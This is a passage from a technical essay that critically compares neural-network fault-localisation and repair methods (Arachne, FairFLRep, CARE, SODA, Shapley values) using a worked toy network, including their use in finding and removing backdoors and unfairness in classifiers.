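Every weight now has two scores, and Arachne selects the Pareto front, meaning the weights that no other weight beats on both scores. Sohn and colleagues keep the scores separate because a weight with a large impact isn't necessarily responsible for the misclassification. In their terms, the gradient measures responsibility and the forward impact measures influence. In the small network, the scores seem to mean almost the opposite, since the gradient of the weight on h1 shows only that changing that weight would help, while the forward impact shows what each weight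 contributes now.

They also have a practical reason for not using the gradient alone. They suspect that it tends to select weights with little forward impact, which a repair then has to change drastically, causing more side effects. In their repair tests, selecting weights by gradient alone did break more correct answers on all three datasets.

### The gradient scores of the small network

The table gives mean absolute values for the three outgoing weights. Forward impact is |activation × weight|, without the normalisation. ∂O/∂a_j is 1 because these weights feed the output directly.

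| Weight on | Gradient, failing | Gradient, passing | Gradient ratio | Impact, failing | Impact, passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 1.64 | 0.06 | 1.55 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| h3 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.44 |

For h2, the gradient ratio is 1.64 / 1.06 = 1.55 and the impact ratio is 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. Both are the highest in their columns, so the weight on h2 is the only one on the Pareto front. Normalising the impacts changes the impact ratios to 0, 0.51 and 0.20 but not their order. The table uses all four passing inputs. Arachne would draw two at random, but any two lead to the same choice.

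DeepFault ranked h1 first on the same six inputs. Arachne drops it because a weight of 0 has no forward impact, however large its gradient. This makes sense for an engineer who wants to know what produced the error, but it rules out a good repair for one who only wants to correct it.

The low score of h3 is more doubtful. The margin on F1 is 4 lower than on P1, a typical passing input. h2 and h3 contribute equally to this drop, since h2 subtracts 4 instead of 2 and h3 adds 2 instead of 4. The ratio still puts h3 far behind h2, because it is higher for contributions that are larger on failing inputs and lower for those that are smaller. Like the spectrum formulas, Arachne also misses a neuron that causes errors by being inactive, because the gradient and forward impact of its outgoing weights are both 0 on the failing inputs.

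### The first version, and what the passing inputs add

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) describes the first, simpler version of the method. It considered only the weights that feed the output layer and used only failing inputs to choose among them. For each failing input, it kept the 20 weights with the largest gradients. It then took the Pareto front of the gradient and the plain product of activation and weight. On the small network, this also selects only the weight on h2.

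The two versions can rank a weight differently when it contributes heavily to every answer, right or wrong. If a weight contributes 10 on both failing and passing inputs, the 2019 version gives it a higher impact than the weight on h2, which contributes 4 on failing inputs. The 2022 version gives it 10/11 = 0.91, below the 1.6 for the weight on h2.

But the comparison with passing inputs only works when their scores are large relative to 1. The passing gradients in the table are 0.06 and 0.13, so dividing by 1.06 or 1.13 barely changes the result. Small values are normal here, because the loss is nearly flat wherever the network is right by a wide margin. Normalised forward impacts can be even smaller. Each hidden neuron in the Fashion-MNIST network receives 784 weights, so the average share is about 0.0013. Unless ∂O/∂a_j is very large, the denominator is about 1.001, and the passing inputs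 have almost no effect on the ranking. Sohn and colleagues report no comparison of the 2022 method with and without the passing inputs, so it is unclear how much those inputs help.

Arachne usually selects very few weights. In the 2022 experiments, it selected an average of 7.6 of the 79,400 weights in the Fashion-MNIST network, and 11.6 and 14.3 weights in the networks for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. A Pareto front with two criteria is normally short whether or not the fault is concentrated, so these counts are not evidence that a few weights caused the errors. If the two scores were unrelated random numbers, the Pareto front of 79,400 weights would contain about 12 on average.

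Better evidence comes from how often the method selects the same weights. In 2019, Sohn and colleagues ran it 30 times on Fashion-MNIST, each time with five shirts that the network had classified as T-shirts. Each run selected about 5 weights, but all the runs together selected only 52 different ones. When the five errors were of mixed types, the runs selected 101 different weights. Some overlap is inevitable, since the weights with the largest gradients feed the outputs for the two confused classes. But random draws from the 512 weights that feed those two outputs would have produced about 129 different weights. So the method favoured particular hidden neurons, although these may have been the ones that respond most strongly to shirts.

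### Where gradients mislead

A gradient reliably predicts the effect of only small changes to a weight. Raising the weight on h1 by 0.1 reduces the loss on F1 by 0.081, close to the 0.082 that the gradient predicts. Raising it by 2 reduces the loss by 1.23, whereas the gradient predicts 1.64. That error is modest because the weight acts directly on the margin. Changing an earlier weight can switch later neurons on or off, which may make the prediction much less accurate.

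The gradient can also be 0 for something that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the one-neuron example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. The neuron is saturated at x = 2, meaning small changes in its input don't change its output.

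Multiplying the gradient by the activation, as forward impact in effect does for the last layer, doesn't solve this problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points out that, for network inputs, the product reflects the input's sign and strength but is still 0 wherever the gradient is 0. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) gives a similar example for a hidden unit, y = 2x, whose value the next step caps at 1. (The paper prints a maximum, but its numbers are only correct with a minimum.) At x = 1 the output depends entirely on y, yet both the gradient and its product with the activation are 0. The problem also appeared in experiments in which *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) varied the saturation of a small network that reads strings of letters.

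 Once one of its units was almost completely saturated, the product of gradient and input was 0 for every letter.

These works assign credit to inputs and hidden units, but weights have the same problem. If the receiving neuron is saturated, the second factor in the weight's gradient is close to 0, and so is the gradient. ∂O/∂a_j can vanish in the same way further along the network, which removes the weight's forward impact too. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), any method that uses only the gradient at a single point is vulnerable. The usual remedy, which Arachne doesn't use, is to average the gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes how gradients in deep networks can fluctuate rapidly between nearby inputs. A ranking based on a few failing inputs might then change considerably if the selection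 were slightly different.

Finally, the size of a gradient depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. If h1 is a ReLU neuron and its incoming weights and bias are all multiplied by 10, its activation on the failing inputs rises from 1 to 10. Its outgoing weight is still 0, so the network gives the same answers. But the gradient ratio of that outgoing weight rises from 0.82 to 8.2, above h2's 1.55, which puts the weight on the Pareto front even though it has no forward impact. For a neuron with a nonzero outgoing weight, dividing that weight by 10 would offset the scaling and keep every answer the same.

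Comparisons between layers have a similar weakness. In the Fashion-MNIST network, a hidden neuron receives 784 weights and an output neuron only 100, so a weight's average share of the forward impact is almost eight times larger in the last layer. The other factor, ∂O/∂a_j, may offset or widen this difference. Because Arachne computes a single Pareto front for all the weights, it may select some of them because of the layer they are in.

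### FairFLRep: looking for the weights behind unfair decisions

*FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) adapts Arachne's scheme to find the weights that contribute most to a "bias bug", in which a classifier treats one group of people worse than another, for example by making more mistakes about women than about men. The networks are binary classifiers that predict gender from photographs of faces, or outcomes such as income or reoffending from tables of personal data.

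FairFLRep examines only the weights that feed the output layer. Openja and colleagues explain that this layer is most directly connected to the classification and that restricting the search saves computation. They also cite earlier work that reduced bias by acting on the output layer. These are good reasons to repair that layer, but they don't show that the unfairness arises there. The output layer can only combine what earlier layers compute, and an earlier layer may compute something less useful for one group.

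When gender is both the predicted answer and the attribute that defines the groups, each weight gets the score:

score = E × g(errors, group 0) / (1 + g(errors, group 1)) − C × g(correct, group 0) / (1 + g(correct, group 1))

Group 0 is the disadvantaged group, and g is either the loss gradient or the forward impact on the inputs named in brackets. Each weight therefore has two scores, and FairFLRep, like Arachne, selects the weights on the Pareto front. A weight scores highly if it influences the errors about group 0 but not those about group 1. Its score falls if it also influences the correct answers about group 0, which a repair should preserve.

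Openja and colleagues define E and C using expected and observed proportions, but the formulas simplify. E is group 0's error rate divided by group 1's, and C is group 1's accuracy divided by group 0's. In their example, a classifier is wrong about three of five women and one of five men, so E is 3 and C is 2. In a more accurate network with error rates of 10% and 5%, E is 2 but C is only 0.95/0.90 = 1.06, so the errors count for almost twice as much as the correct answers.

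When the groups are defined by an attribute other than the one the network predicts, such as race in a network that predicts gender, FairFLRep changes the score to compare the two groups within each class. Openja and colleagues define these sets as containing only correctly classified inputs, so the ranking doesn't use the errors. A high score then means that a weight matters more to correct answers about one group than about the other, which is different from being responsible for a mistake.

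### Did the fairness-aware localisation help?

Openja and colleagues replaced their localisation step with Arachne's and kept their own repair step, which searches for new values of the selected weights that reduce a chosen measure of unfairness. They compared this hybrid, FairArachne, with their original method on eight face classifiers and four measures of unfairness, with 30 runs of each. The classifiers predicted gender, which also defined the groups used to measure unfairness.

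The full method was fairer than the hybrid in 7 of the 32 comparisons, with no meaningful difference in 23. It was more accurate in 4 and about as accurate in 26. The full method was fairer than unmodified Arachne in 29 of 32 comparisons. Since the hybrid differs from the full method only in localisation, most of that advantage probably comes from the repair step. Openja and colleagues conclude that fairness matters in both steps, but with 23 ties, the evidence for the localisation step is weak in this setting.

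The results were better on tabular data. For three of the four measures, the full method was fairer than the hybrid in 12 of 21 comparisons, tied in 8 and was less fair in 1. But its accuracy was lower in 7 comparisons and higher in 3.

Localisation may still matter despite the many ties on the face classifiers. The hybrid took its failing inputs only from the disadvantaged group, so Arachne's localisation already used some information about the groups and may often have selected much the same weights as the other ranking. A hybrid that repaired randomly chosen weights from the last layer would show whether either ranking helps, but Openja and colleagues didn't include one.

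The FairFLRep experiments included a hybrid that selected neurons with D*, a spectrum-based localisation formula, and then used the same repair step as FairFLRep. On the face classifiers, FairFLRep was fairer than the hybrid in 15 comparisons, tied in 7 and was less fair in 4. These add up to 26, although the paper gives a total of 32. This favours gradients over D*, which also did worst on CIFAR-10 in the DeepFault experiments, but another spectrum formula might do as well as gradients.

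Openja and colleagues object that spectrum-based methods rely on correlations and may miss the causes of unfair treatment. Much the same objection applies to their own scores, because a gradient only predicts the effect of a tiny change. Nobody has made the change and rerun the network to check whether the answer differs.

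## How do causal methods test whether a neuron produces an error?

Causal methods test a neuron by holding it at a chosen value, rerunning the later layers and checking whether errors disappear or new ones appear. Researchers call this an intervention and write it do(neuron = value). *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduces CARE, a repair tool that uses interventions. CARE ranks a network's hidden neurons by their effect on an unwanted behaviour, then adjusts the weights of the highest-ranked neurons.

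### A network as a causal model

Sun and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a medicine. A patient's age affects both whether doctors prescribe it and how fast the patient recovers, so comparing patients who did and didn't take it mixes the effect of the medicine with the effect of age. Giving the medicine regardless of age would separate the two effects. In the small network, the shadow corresponds to age because it might both switch on h1 and disturb the other two neurons.

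A structural causal model describes such a situation with equations. It has a set of variables to explain, a set of background variables that it takes as given, a probability distribution over the background variables, and one function for each variable to explain:

xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of xᵢ, uᵢ)

The parents of xᵢ are the variables that directly affect it, and uᵢ is a background variable. The intervention do(xᵢ = β) replaces the function for xᵢ with the constant β and leaves all the other functions unchanged. The parents and uᵢ then no longer affect xᵢ, but xᵢ still affects the variables computed from it.

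In medicine, nobody knows these functions exactly, and researchers often disagree about which variables affect which. In a feed-forward network, where information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, all the functions are known. A neuron's parents are the neurons that feed it, and its function is a weighted sum of their outputs followed by the activation function. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) sets out this correspondence. The background variables stand for whatever produced the data. They may affect several inputs at once, but the inputs do not affect each other. For example, someone could paint over one part of a picture without changing the neighbouring pixels. A recurrent network feeds its own earlier results back in, so it has loops, and researchers must first unfold it into a sequence of time steps.

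A neural network is a computer program, so intervening on a neuron only requires overwriting one number during the calculation. The result is exact for a given input. But the causal model covers only the network, so it can't explain why a picture had a shadow or why training produced the network's weights.

### Interventions on the small network

Without any intervention, the small network gets two of its six answers wrong. Setting h1 to 0 changes nothing, because its outgoing weight is 0. Setting h2 to 0 removes its −4 contribution to the margin on both failing inputs, which raises the margin from −1.5 to 2.5 and makes all six answers correct. Setting h3 to 0 leaves only P3 correct.

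So h1 accompanies the errors but doesn't produce them, which the hit spectrum couldn't show. h3 has the largest effect, but it adds to the score of the correct class on every input. An engineer who ranked neurons by how many answers an intervention changes would therefore start with h3, which the network needs. The direction of the effect matters more than its size, because a neuron is suspicious when disabling it reduces errors.

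But 0 is an arbitrary value, and h3 is never 0 on any of the six inputs. The number of wrong answers depends heavily on the chosen value:

| Neuron held at the same value on all inputs | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 wrong | 2 wrong | 2 wrong |
| h2 | 0 wrong | 0 wrong | 3 wrong |
| h3 | 5 wrong | 2 wrong | 0 wrong |

Holding h3 at 2, its value on three of the four passing inputs, corrects both errors just as well as holding h2 at 0. Setting neurons to 0 suggests that h2 causes the errors and h3 does not, but 0 happens to be a helpful value for h2 and a harmful one for h3. The table gives about as much reason to attribute the errors to the low value of h3 as to the high value of h2.

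### How CARE scores a neuron

To avoid relying on a single value, researchers average. For a treatment that is either present or absent, the average causal effect on an outcome y is:

ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

E means the average over inputs. A neuron can take many values, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who study the effect of a network's inputs on its outputs, compare one value α with a baseline:

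ACE of α = E[y | do(x = α)] − baseline

The baseline is the first term averaged uniformly over all values of α between the lowest and highest possible values of x. If x makes no difference, the two terms are equal and the effect is 0.

CARE leaves out the baseline. Its causal attribution of a hidden neuron x is:

E[y | do(x = β)]

Here y measures the undesired behaviour. Sun and colleagues estimate the formula's value by sampling inputs, holding the neuron at β and averaging y, but they don't state how they choose β. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by an overlapping team, describes CARE's score as an average over several sampled values of β. Chattopadhyay and colleagues subtract that average as their baseline.

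Zhang and Sun (2022) describe the same approach in more detail in *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*. They find a neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data and generate evenly spaced values between them. They measure the network's unfairness with the neuron held at each value and average the results. They consider the neuron responsible if this average is higher than the network's unfairness without any intervention.

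The definition of y depends on the behaviour an engineer wants to remove:

- For unfairness, y is the difference in the favourable class's score between two inputs that differ only in a protected feature, such as gender.
- For a backdoor, y is the score of the attacker's chosen class. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, usually planted through altered training data, that makes the network give this class whenever an input contains a certain trigger.
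- For a safety violation, y is the score of the desirable class.

The last definition is odd because a high y means less of the undesired behaviour. The algorithm as printed still selects the top 10% of neurons, and Sun and colleagues don't mention reversing the order.

### What the score does on the small network

The table below shows the averaged score for the small network. Here y is the share of wrong answers, and the score uses three evenly spaced values from each neuron's observed range.

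| Neuron | Values | Wrong answers out of 6 | Average share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.33 |
| h2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.17 |
| h3 | 1, 1.5, 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 0.22 |

Neuron h1 gets the highest score, although it is the only one with no effect. Holding h1 doesn't change the error rate, while holding h2 at 0 or 1, or h3 at 2, removes both errors and so lowers their scores. Using more closely spaced values doesn't change the order. Under Zhang and Sun's rule, no neuron would count as responsible, since no score exceeds the original error rate of 0.33.

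The score makes more sense on inputs that the network handles correctly. On P1 to P4 alone, with the same values, forcing h2 to 2 makes P3 wrong, so h2 scores 0.08 while h1 and h3 score 0. Here the score measures whether a neuron can create the error, whereas a high score on failing inputs means only that holding the neuron at a fixed value doesn't remove the error. CARE is therefore probably best suited to backdoors, where a neuron may be inactive on ordinary inputs and push the network towards the attacker's class when a trigger activates it. For ordinary misclassifications, it seems safer to score passing and failing inputs separately.

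### The census example and the cost

Sun and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure on a network with five hidden layers that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They require the probability of a high-income prediction to differ by no more than 1% between women and men. The measured difference is 1.30%, so the network fails this requirement.

CARE generates 12,400 samples and analyses all the hidden neurons in 120 seconds. A few have unusually high scores, including the 11th neuron in the third hidden layer and the 3rd in the fifth. CARE selects the top 10% (13 neurons). The repair step then searches for new weights for these neurons with particle swarm optimisation, which moves many candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far. The difference falls to 0.70% and accuracy drops from 0.88 to 0.86.

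The example uses three measures of unfairness. The test compares groups, the ranking compares scores within pairs of nearly identical people, and the search counts the pairs in which the two people receive different answers. These measures are related, but the neuron that matters most for one may not matter most for another.

Sun and colleagues say the computation needed for localisation is O(n), meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of neurons n. Each neuron needs a separate run for every sampled input and every value of β, whereas backpropagation computes the gradients of all the neurons in one backward pass. Localisation took about half a minute to three minutes in their experiments, but the networks for fairness and safety had only 139 to 305 neurons. The three image networks had 31,610 to 107,595, and CARE analysed only their dense layers, where every neuron receives input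 from the whole preceding layer.

### Results for the whole repair

Most of the CARE results measure localisation and repair together. Sun and colleagues repaired six combinations of network and protected feature, using three networks trained on census, credit and bank marketing data. Unfairness fell by 61.9% on average, and accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. A competing method, which also adjusts selected weights but finds them with a probabilistic model of the network, reduced unfairness by 45.1%. Three of the six cases remained above Sun and colleagues' own limit of 1%, although they describe all the repairs as successful. The worst was the credit network, where the difference between women and men fell only from 5.24% to 3.74%.

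To test backdoor repair, the researchers trained networks on images of traffic signs, handwritten digits and clothing, and planted a small white square as the trigger. The square made the networks choose the attacker's class on over 98% of images. CARE reduced this rate to less than 1% with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate comparison on two networks, CARE reduced the attack's success by 99.9%, compared with 19.3% for NNRepair, which locates faults from activation patterns and repairs a single layer.

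The safety tests used three networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. On 10,000 inputs for which each original network had broken a safety rule, the repaired networks broke it less than 1% of the time. They still satisfied the rule on another 10,000 inputs that the original networks had handled correctly. The improvement was 99.6%, slightly larger than the 97.4% achieved with PRDNN, a repair method based on linear programming.

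None of these comparisons shows that CARE found the right neurons, because the competing tools also repair networks differently.

### Results for the localisation alone

Sun and colleagues tested the ranking separately by running the same search on neurons chosen by CARE, by gradient, or at random, and on all the neurons. The table gives the average share of the misbehaviour removed, followed by the accuracy lost in percentage points, both calculated from their individual results.

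| Task | CARE | Gradient | Random | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, 6 cases | 62%, 1.5 points | 74%, 17.8 | 74%, 11.8 | 68%, 20.1 |
| Backdoors, 3 networks | 99%, −0.1 | 27%, 0.2 | 6%, 2.3 | 36%, 0.4 |
| Safety, 3 networks | 99.8%, 0 | 36%, 0 | 24%, 0 | 74%, 0 |

(Some of the averages in the paper's text are different. The text also credits the gradient method with an improvement above 90% on a safety network for which the table gives 14%. A footnote mentions a corrected bug affecting that network, so the text may be out of date.)

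The backdoor and safety results are the best evidence for CARE's localisation. CARE removed more than 98% of the misbehaviour in all six networks, while the same search on random neurons usually removed little. The exception was a safety network that was easier to fix, where the search removed 64% of violations using random neurons and 92% using gradient-selected neurons.

The fairness results are harder to interpret, since repairing random neurons reduced unfairness more than repairing the ones CARE selected. That reduction may not mean much by itself, because a network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this measure but useless. CARE's repairs had the advantage of preserving accuracy. But Sun and colleagues chose how heavily the search should weigh accuracy after seeing how different settings affected CARE's repairs, then used the same settings for the other selections.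 Random or gradient-selected neurons might have done better with settings chosen for them.

Repairing all the neurons isn't a fair test of whether localisation is necessary, because that search had many more weights to adjust in the same amount of time and stopped before it converged.

Even the strong results show only that the selected neurons, like h1 in the small network, are good places to make a change, not that they produced the misbehaviour.

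### Are gradients only correlations?

Sun and colleagues argue that a gradient-based method "draws conclusion based on statistical correlations", and that CARE instead finds the neurons that cause the defect. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (Vares and Johnson, 2025), a short review of the field, makes a similar criticism of conventional repair methods. The criticism is fair for spectrum-based methods, which count how often neuron activity and errors occur together, but I think it is wrong for gradients.

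A gradient measures the effect of a very small intervention. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show this in their argument for causal methods, where they define the individual causal effect as the change in a network's output on one input when a neuron takes a new value. If the new value is the old one plus a tiny amount ε, dividing the effect by ε gives the gradient. On F1, for example, raising h2 from 2 to 2.01 lowers the margin from −1.5 to −1.52. Dividing the change of −0.02 by 0.01 gives −2, which is exactly the gradient of the margin with respect to h2.

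Across the six inputs, h1 correlates perfectly with failure, but the gradient of the margin with respect to h1 is 0. Backpropagation computes this gradient from the network's actual functions, so a shadow that affects several neurons at once can't make an unrelated neuron appear to affect the margin. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use derivatives to estimate their causal effects faster. On one handwritten-digit network, an approximation using second derivatives cut the time per calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04.

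One difference, however, is that gradients measure the effect of a tiny change, while the interventions in CARE can be large. To correct F1, h2 has to fall from 2 to below 1.25, so a tiny change leaves the answer wrong. If the outcome is the number of wrong answers, its gradient is 0 almost everywhere, but a large intervention can still reveal an effect. Large interventions can also reveal the effect of saturated neurons, which gradients miss.

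Methods also differ in whether they average an input's effect over many values of the other inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that most methods give an input different credit depending on the values of the other inputs. Their example is the function y = ab, with both inputs starting at 2. When a rises to 3, a method that averages gradients along a path gives a credit of about 3.5 if b has risen to 5, but about 51 if b has risen to 100. They call this misleading because a has the same value in both cases. But changing a from 3 back to 2 would lower y by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second, so the difference is real. An average over many values of b describes how a usually matters, but an engineer investigating one failure needs the effect in that case, which is easy to measure by rerunning the network on the same example with the value changed.

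The two methods may also measure different outcomes, which affects the comparison in the table. As Sun and colleagues describe it, their gradient method used the gradient of the favourable output, while CARE's fairness score used the difference between two people's outputs. A neuron that raises everyone's chance of a favourable answer equally has a large gradient but contributes nothing to unfairness. Changing such neurons could easily damage accuracy, which might explain some of the 17.8 points lost. Computing the gradient of the unfairness itself would be a better test.

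### Values that never occur

Setting h3 to 0 made five answers wrong, but h3 is never 0 on the six inputs, so the result may reveal little about how the network normally works. This objection applies to interventions in general, and it is more serious in deep networks, where later layers learned to handle only the activations that earlier layers produce.

Zhang and Sun use only values from the observed range, which solves part of the problem but still allows unnatural combinations. For example, holding h2 at 0 on P1 leaves h3 at 2, a pair that none of the six inputs produces. Another option is to copy the neuron's value from a passing input, which researchers also do in language models, where they call it causal tracing. Copying either h2 or h3 from P1 into F1 raises the margin to 0.5 and corrects the answer. Although the copied value is realistic, its combination with the other neurons'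 values still isn't. Avoiding such combinations would require changing several neurons together, so the test would no longer isolate one neuron.

The observed range can also be too narrow. Sun and colleagues encountered this problem in 2024 with SODA, a tool for finding semantic backdoors. The trigger for a semantic backdoor is an ordinary feature of the input. In one of their examples, a network classifies green cars as frogs. An engineer who doesn't know the trigger may have only normal pictures, and the neurons responsible may never become active on them. The same problem occurs in the small network if we use only its passing inputs. On those inputs, h1 is always 0 and h2 is never above 1, so interventions within those ranges cause no errors.

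SODA therefore adds 1 to whatever value the neuron has and computes:

causal attribution = | E[y] − E[y | do(x = x + 1)] |

Here y is the score of one class. The formula subtracts the original outcome, so a neuron with no effect gets 0. If y is instead the margin, h1 gets 0 and h2 and h3 each get 2. These scores equal the absolute values of the outgoing weights, and also of the gradients. SODA's intervention and a gradient produce the same ranking for neurons that feed the class scores directly.

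Sun and colleagues tested this ranking on 14 networks with planted semantic backdoors. They called a neuron guilty if it was unusually active on inputs with the trigger but not on clean ones. Using only clean inputs, SODA's analysis identified 90.3% of the guilty neurons on average, compared with 63.2% for influence estimation, a method that researchers usually apply to training data. It also flagged 26.7% of the neurons that were unusually active only on clean inputs, while influence estimation flagged 76.4%.

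This tests localisation without a repair, which is rare. The definition of guilt is still based on association, though, and h1 would meet it. The agreement does show that many neurons that accompany the trigger also strongly affect the attacker's class. The two findings are more convincing together than either is alone, because one comes from activations on infected inputs and the other from interventions on clean ones.

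### Effects that cancel

Averaging over a neuron's values can hide a large effect. The small network's mean margin over all six inputs is 1.17. Holding h3 at 1 lowers it to 0.17, and holding h3 at 2 raises it to 2.17. These two values average to 1.17, the same as for h1, which has no effect. A method that averages the margin over the range of h3 would therefore make h3 appear irrelevant.

Taking the absolute value of each change before averaging prevents increases on some inputs from cancelling decreases on others. The result is 1 for h3 and 0 for h1. But this discards the direction of the effect, so a neuron that the network needs can again look faulty. SODA takes the absolute value only after averaging over inputs, so the cancellation can still occur.

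Reporting the effect of each value separately for passing and failing inputs is more informative. On failing inputs, h2 causes no errors at a value of 0 or 1 and two errors at 2, while h3 causes two errors at 1 and none at 2. An engineer can see from this which values are harmful. But a large network would produce too many such results for anyone to read, so a summary is necessary.

### How concentrated is the responsibility?

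CARE selects 10% of the neurons however the scores are distributed. In the census example, a few neurons clearly stood out, which Sun and colleagues took as a sign that changing only those might be enough. Zhang and Sun's results suggest that the share of neurons involved varies a great deal. In a census network similar to the one above, 33 neurons, or 26.6%, raised unfairness between women and men above its original level when held at values across their range. Across ten combinations of network and protected features, drawn from four networks, the share of such neurons ranged from 9.6% to 86.3%.

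The case with 86.3% was a network that predicts reoffending, with gender and race considered together. The scores of its responsible neurons were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.2% of their mean. Selecting the top 10% would therefore depend on tiny differences, which a slightly different sample of inputs could probably reverse. Zhang and Sun instead use the distribution to decide what to change, choosing the training data if responsibility is more uneven among the input features and the way the network learns if it is more uneven among the neurons.

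A neuron's score can also be low because another neuron has the same effect, so disabling either one alone changes nothing. Interventions on single neurons can't detect this redundancy. One attempt to account for it uses Shapley values, which average a neuron's effect over many groups of other neurons.

CARE changes one neuron at a time, so the computation it needs is proportional to the number of neurons. Testing every possible group of neurons would take exponentially more, since 13 neurons already form 8,191 groups. Vares and Johnson list computation as a main obstacle and write that the complexity of causal models grows exponentially with the number of variables, which would be true of testing every group but isn't true of CARE. They also describe a newer method from 2024, counterfactual causality-based repair, which traces how an outcome would have differed if particular neurons had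 behaved differently. They note that it sometimes reduces accuracy and that its use on larger networks remains uncertain.

Their most important complaint is that causal repair has no standard benchmark. Their comparison of methods contains no numbers, and the papers use different networks, properties and measures of success. A benchmark would need to test localisation before any repair. For CARE, this could be as simple as holding the 13 selected neurons at values from fairly treated cases and measuring how much of the unfairness disappears. Sun and colleagues report the unfairness only after the search has changed the weights.

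## What if no single neuron is responsible?

CARE, the repair tool built by Sun and colleagues, tests one neuron at a time, so it can overlook neurons that cause an error together. A second made-up example shows how. Two neurons, a and b, both lower the margin of the correct class:

m = 1 − 2a − 2b

On one failing input, neurons a and b are both 1, so the margin is −3 and the answer is wrong. Silencing either neuron alone, by holding it at 0, raises the margin only to −1, so the answer stays wrong. Silencing both raises the margin to 1 and corrects the answer. An engineer who tested each neuron separately and counted wrong answers would conclude that neither matters.

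Recording the margin instead of the answer would solve the problem here, because silencing either neuron raises the margin by 2. But this doesn't always work. Suppose a and b feed a later neuron c that can't rise above 1:

c = min(a + b, 1)  and  m = 1 − 2c

With a = b = 1, the margin is −1. Silencing a leaves c at 1, because b alone is enough to keep it there, so the margin doesn't move at all. The gradient of the margin is also 0 for both neurons, since a tiny change to either leaves c at its limit. Only silencing both reveals that they matter. (DeepFault's counts, which involve no intervention, would still flag both neurons if they were active only on failing inputs.)

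### Sharing responsibility with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Applied to neurons, it silences them one after another in some order, credits each neuron with the change that occurs when its turn comes, and averages over all possible orders. For n neurons, the value of neuron i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

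The sum runs over every group S of neurons that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of neurons in S, and v(S) is the outcome after silencing them. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the neurons in S come before i.

In the first example above, let v be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Silencing a first changes nothing, so b then gets all the credit for correcting the answer. If we silence b first, a gets the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each neuron a Shapley value of 1/2. The two values add up to 1, the whole effect of silencing both. Shapley values always add up in this way, and a neuron that never changes the outcome gets 0.

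The average has a drawback for repair, because a value of 1/2 can also mean that changing either of two neurons is enough. In the small network from earlier sections, copying either h2 or h3 from the passing input P1 into the failing input F1 corrects the answer. Whichever is copied first gets the credit, so h2 and h3 each get 1/2 and h1 gets 0. An engineer who sees two values of 1/2 can't tell whether to change both neurons or just one. Values can also become very small. If an answer becomes correct only after the engineer silences a particular set of 50 neurons, each of them gets 1/50.

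Exact Shapley values require the outcome for every group of neurons, and n neurons form 2ⁿ groups. The network that Sohn and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST has only 100 hidden neurons, but they form about 1.3 × 10³⁰ groups. At a billion runs per second, testing every group on one failing input would take around 40 trillion years. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Sampling random orders of neurons takes far fewer runs, but 1,000 orders of 100 neurons would still take about 100,000 runs per input.

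Another difficulty, besides the amount of computation, is that silencing an arbitrary group of neurons can produce combinations of activations that don't occur on real inputs, as CARE's interventions can. Larger groups make this more likely, and the formula gives equal weight to every group size, so about half of the weight falls on groups that contain more than half of the neurons.

### Deep SHAP, a cheaper estimate

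Deep SHAP estimates Shapley values with a single backward pass. It builds on DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It compares the network's activations on the input with those on a reference input and replaces each nonlinear step with a straight line between the two.

Suppose the neuron c has a limit of 1, and a and b are both 0 on the reference input. Between the reference and the failing input, a + b rises by 2 but c rises by only 1, so Deep SHAP treats c as rising by half a unit for each unit of a or b. The margin falls by 2 for each unit of c, so a and b each get a score of 1 × ½ × (−2) = −1. The two scores add up to −2, which is the whole fall in the margin from 1 to −1. The exact Shapley values are also −1 each, while the gradient is 0 for both neurons.

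The match is partly luck. If a were 2 instead of 1, either neuron would still be enough to push c to its limit, so the exact values would stay equal. Deep SHAP would assign neuron a twice as much blame as neuron b, because it divides the change in proportion to how far each neuron's value moved. The estimate also depends on the reference input, which someone has to choose.

### Scoring a pathway with NP-SBFL

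NP-SBFL, the method in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, extends DeepFault to sequences of neurons that run through all the hidden layers. It begins with layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the score of the class the network chose and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, then repeats this backwards through the network. Neuron j receives the relevance:

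Rⱼ = Σₖ [ xⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ xᵢwᵢₖ ] × Rₖ

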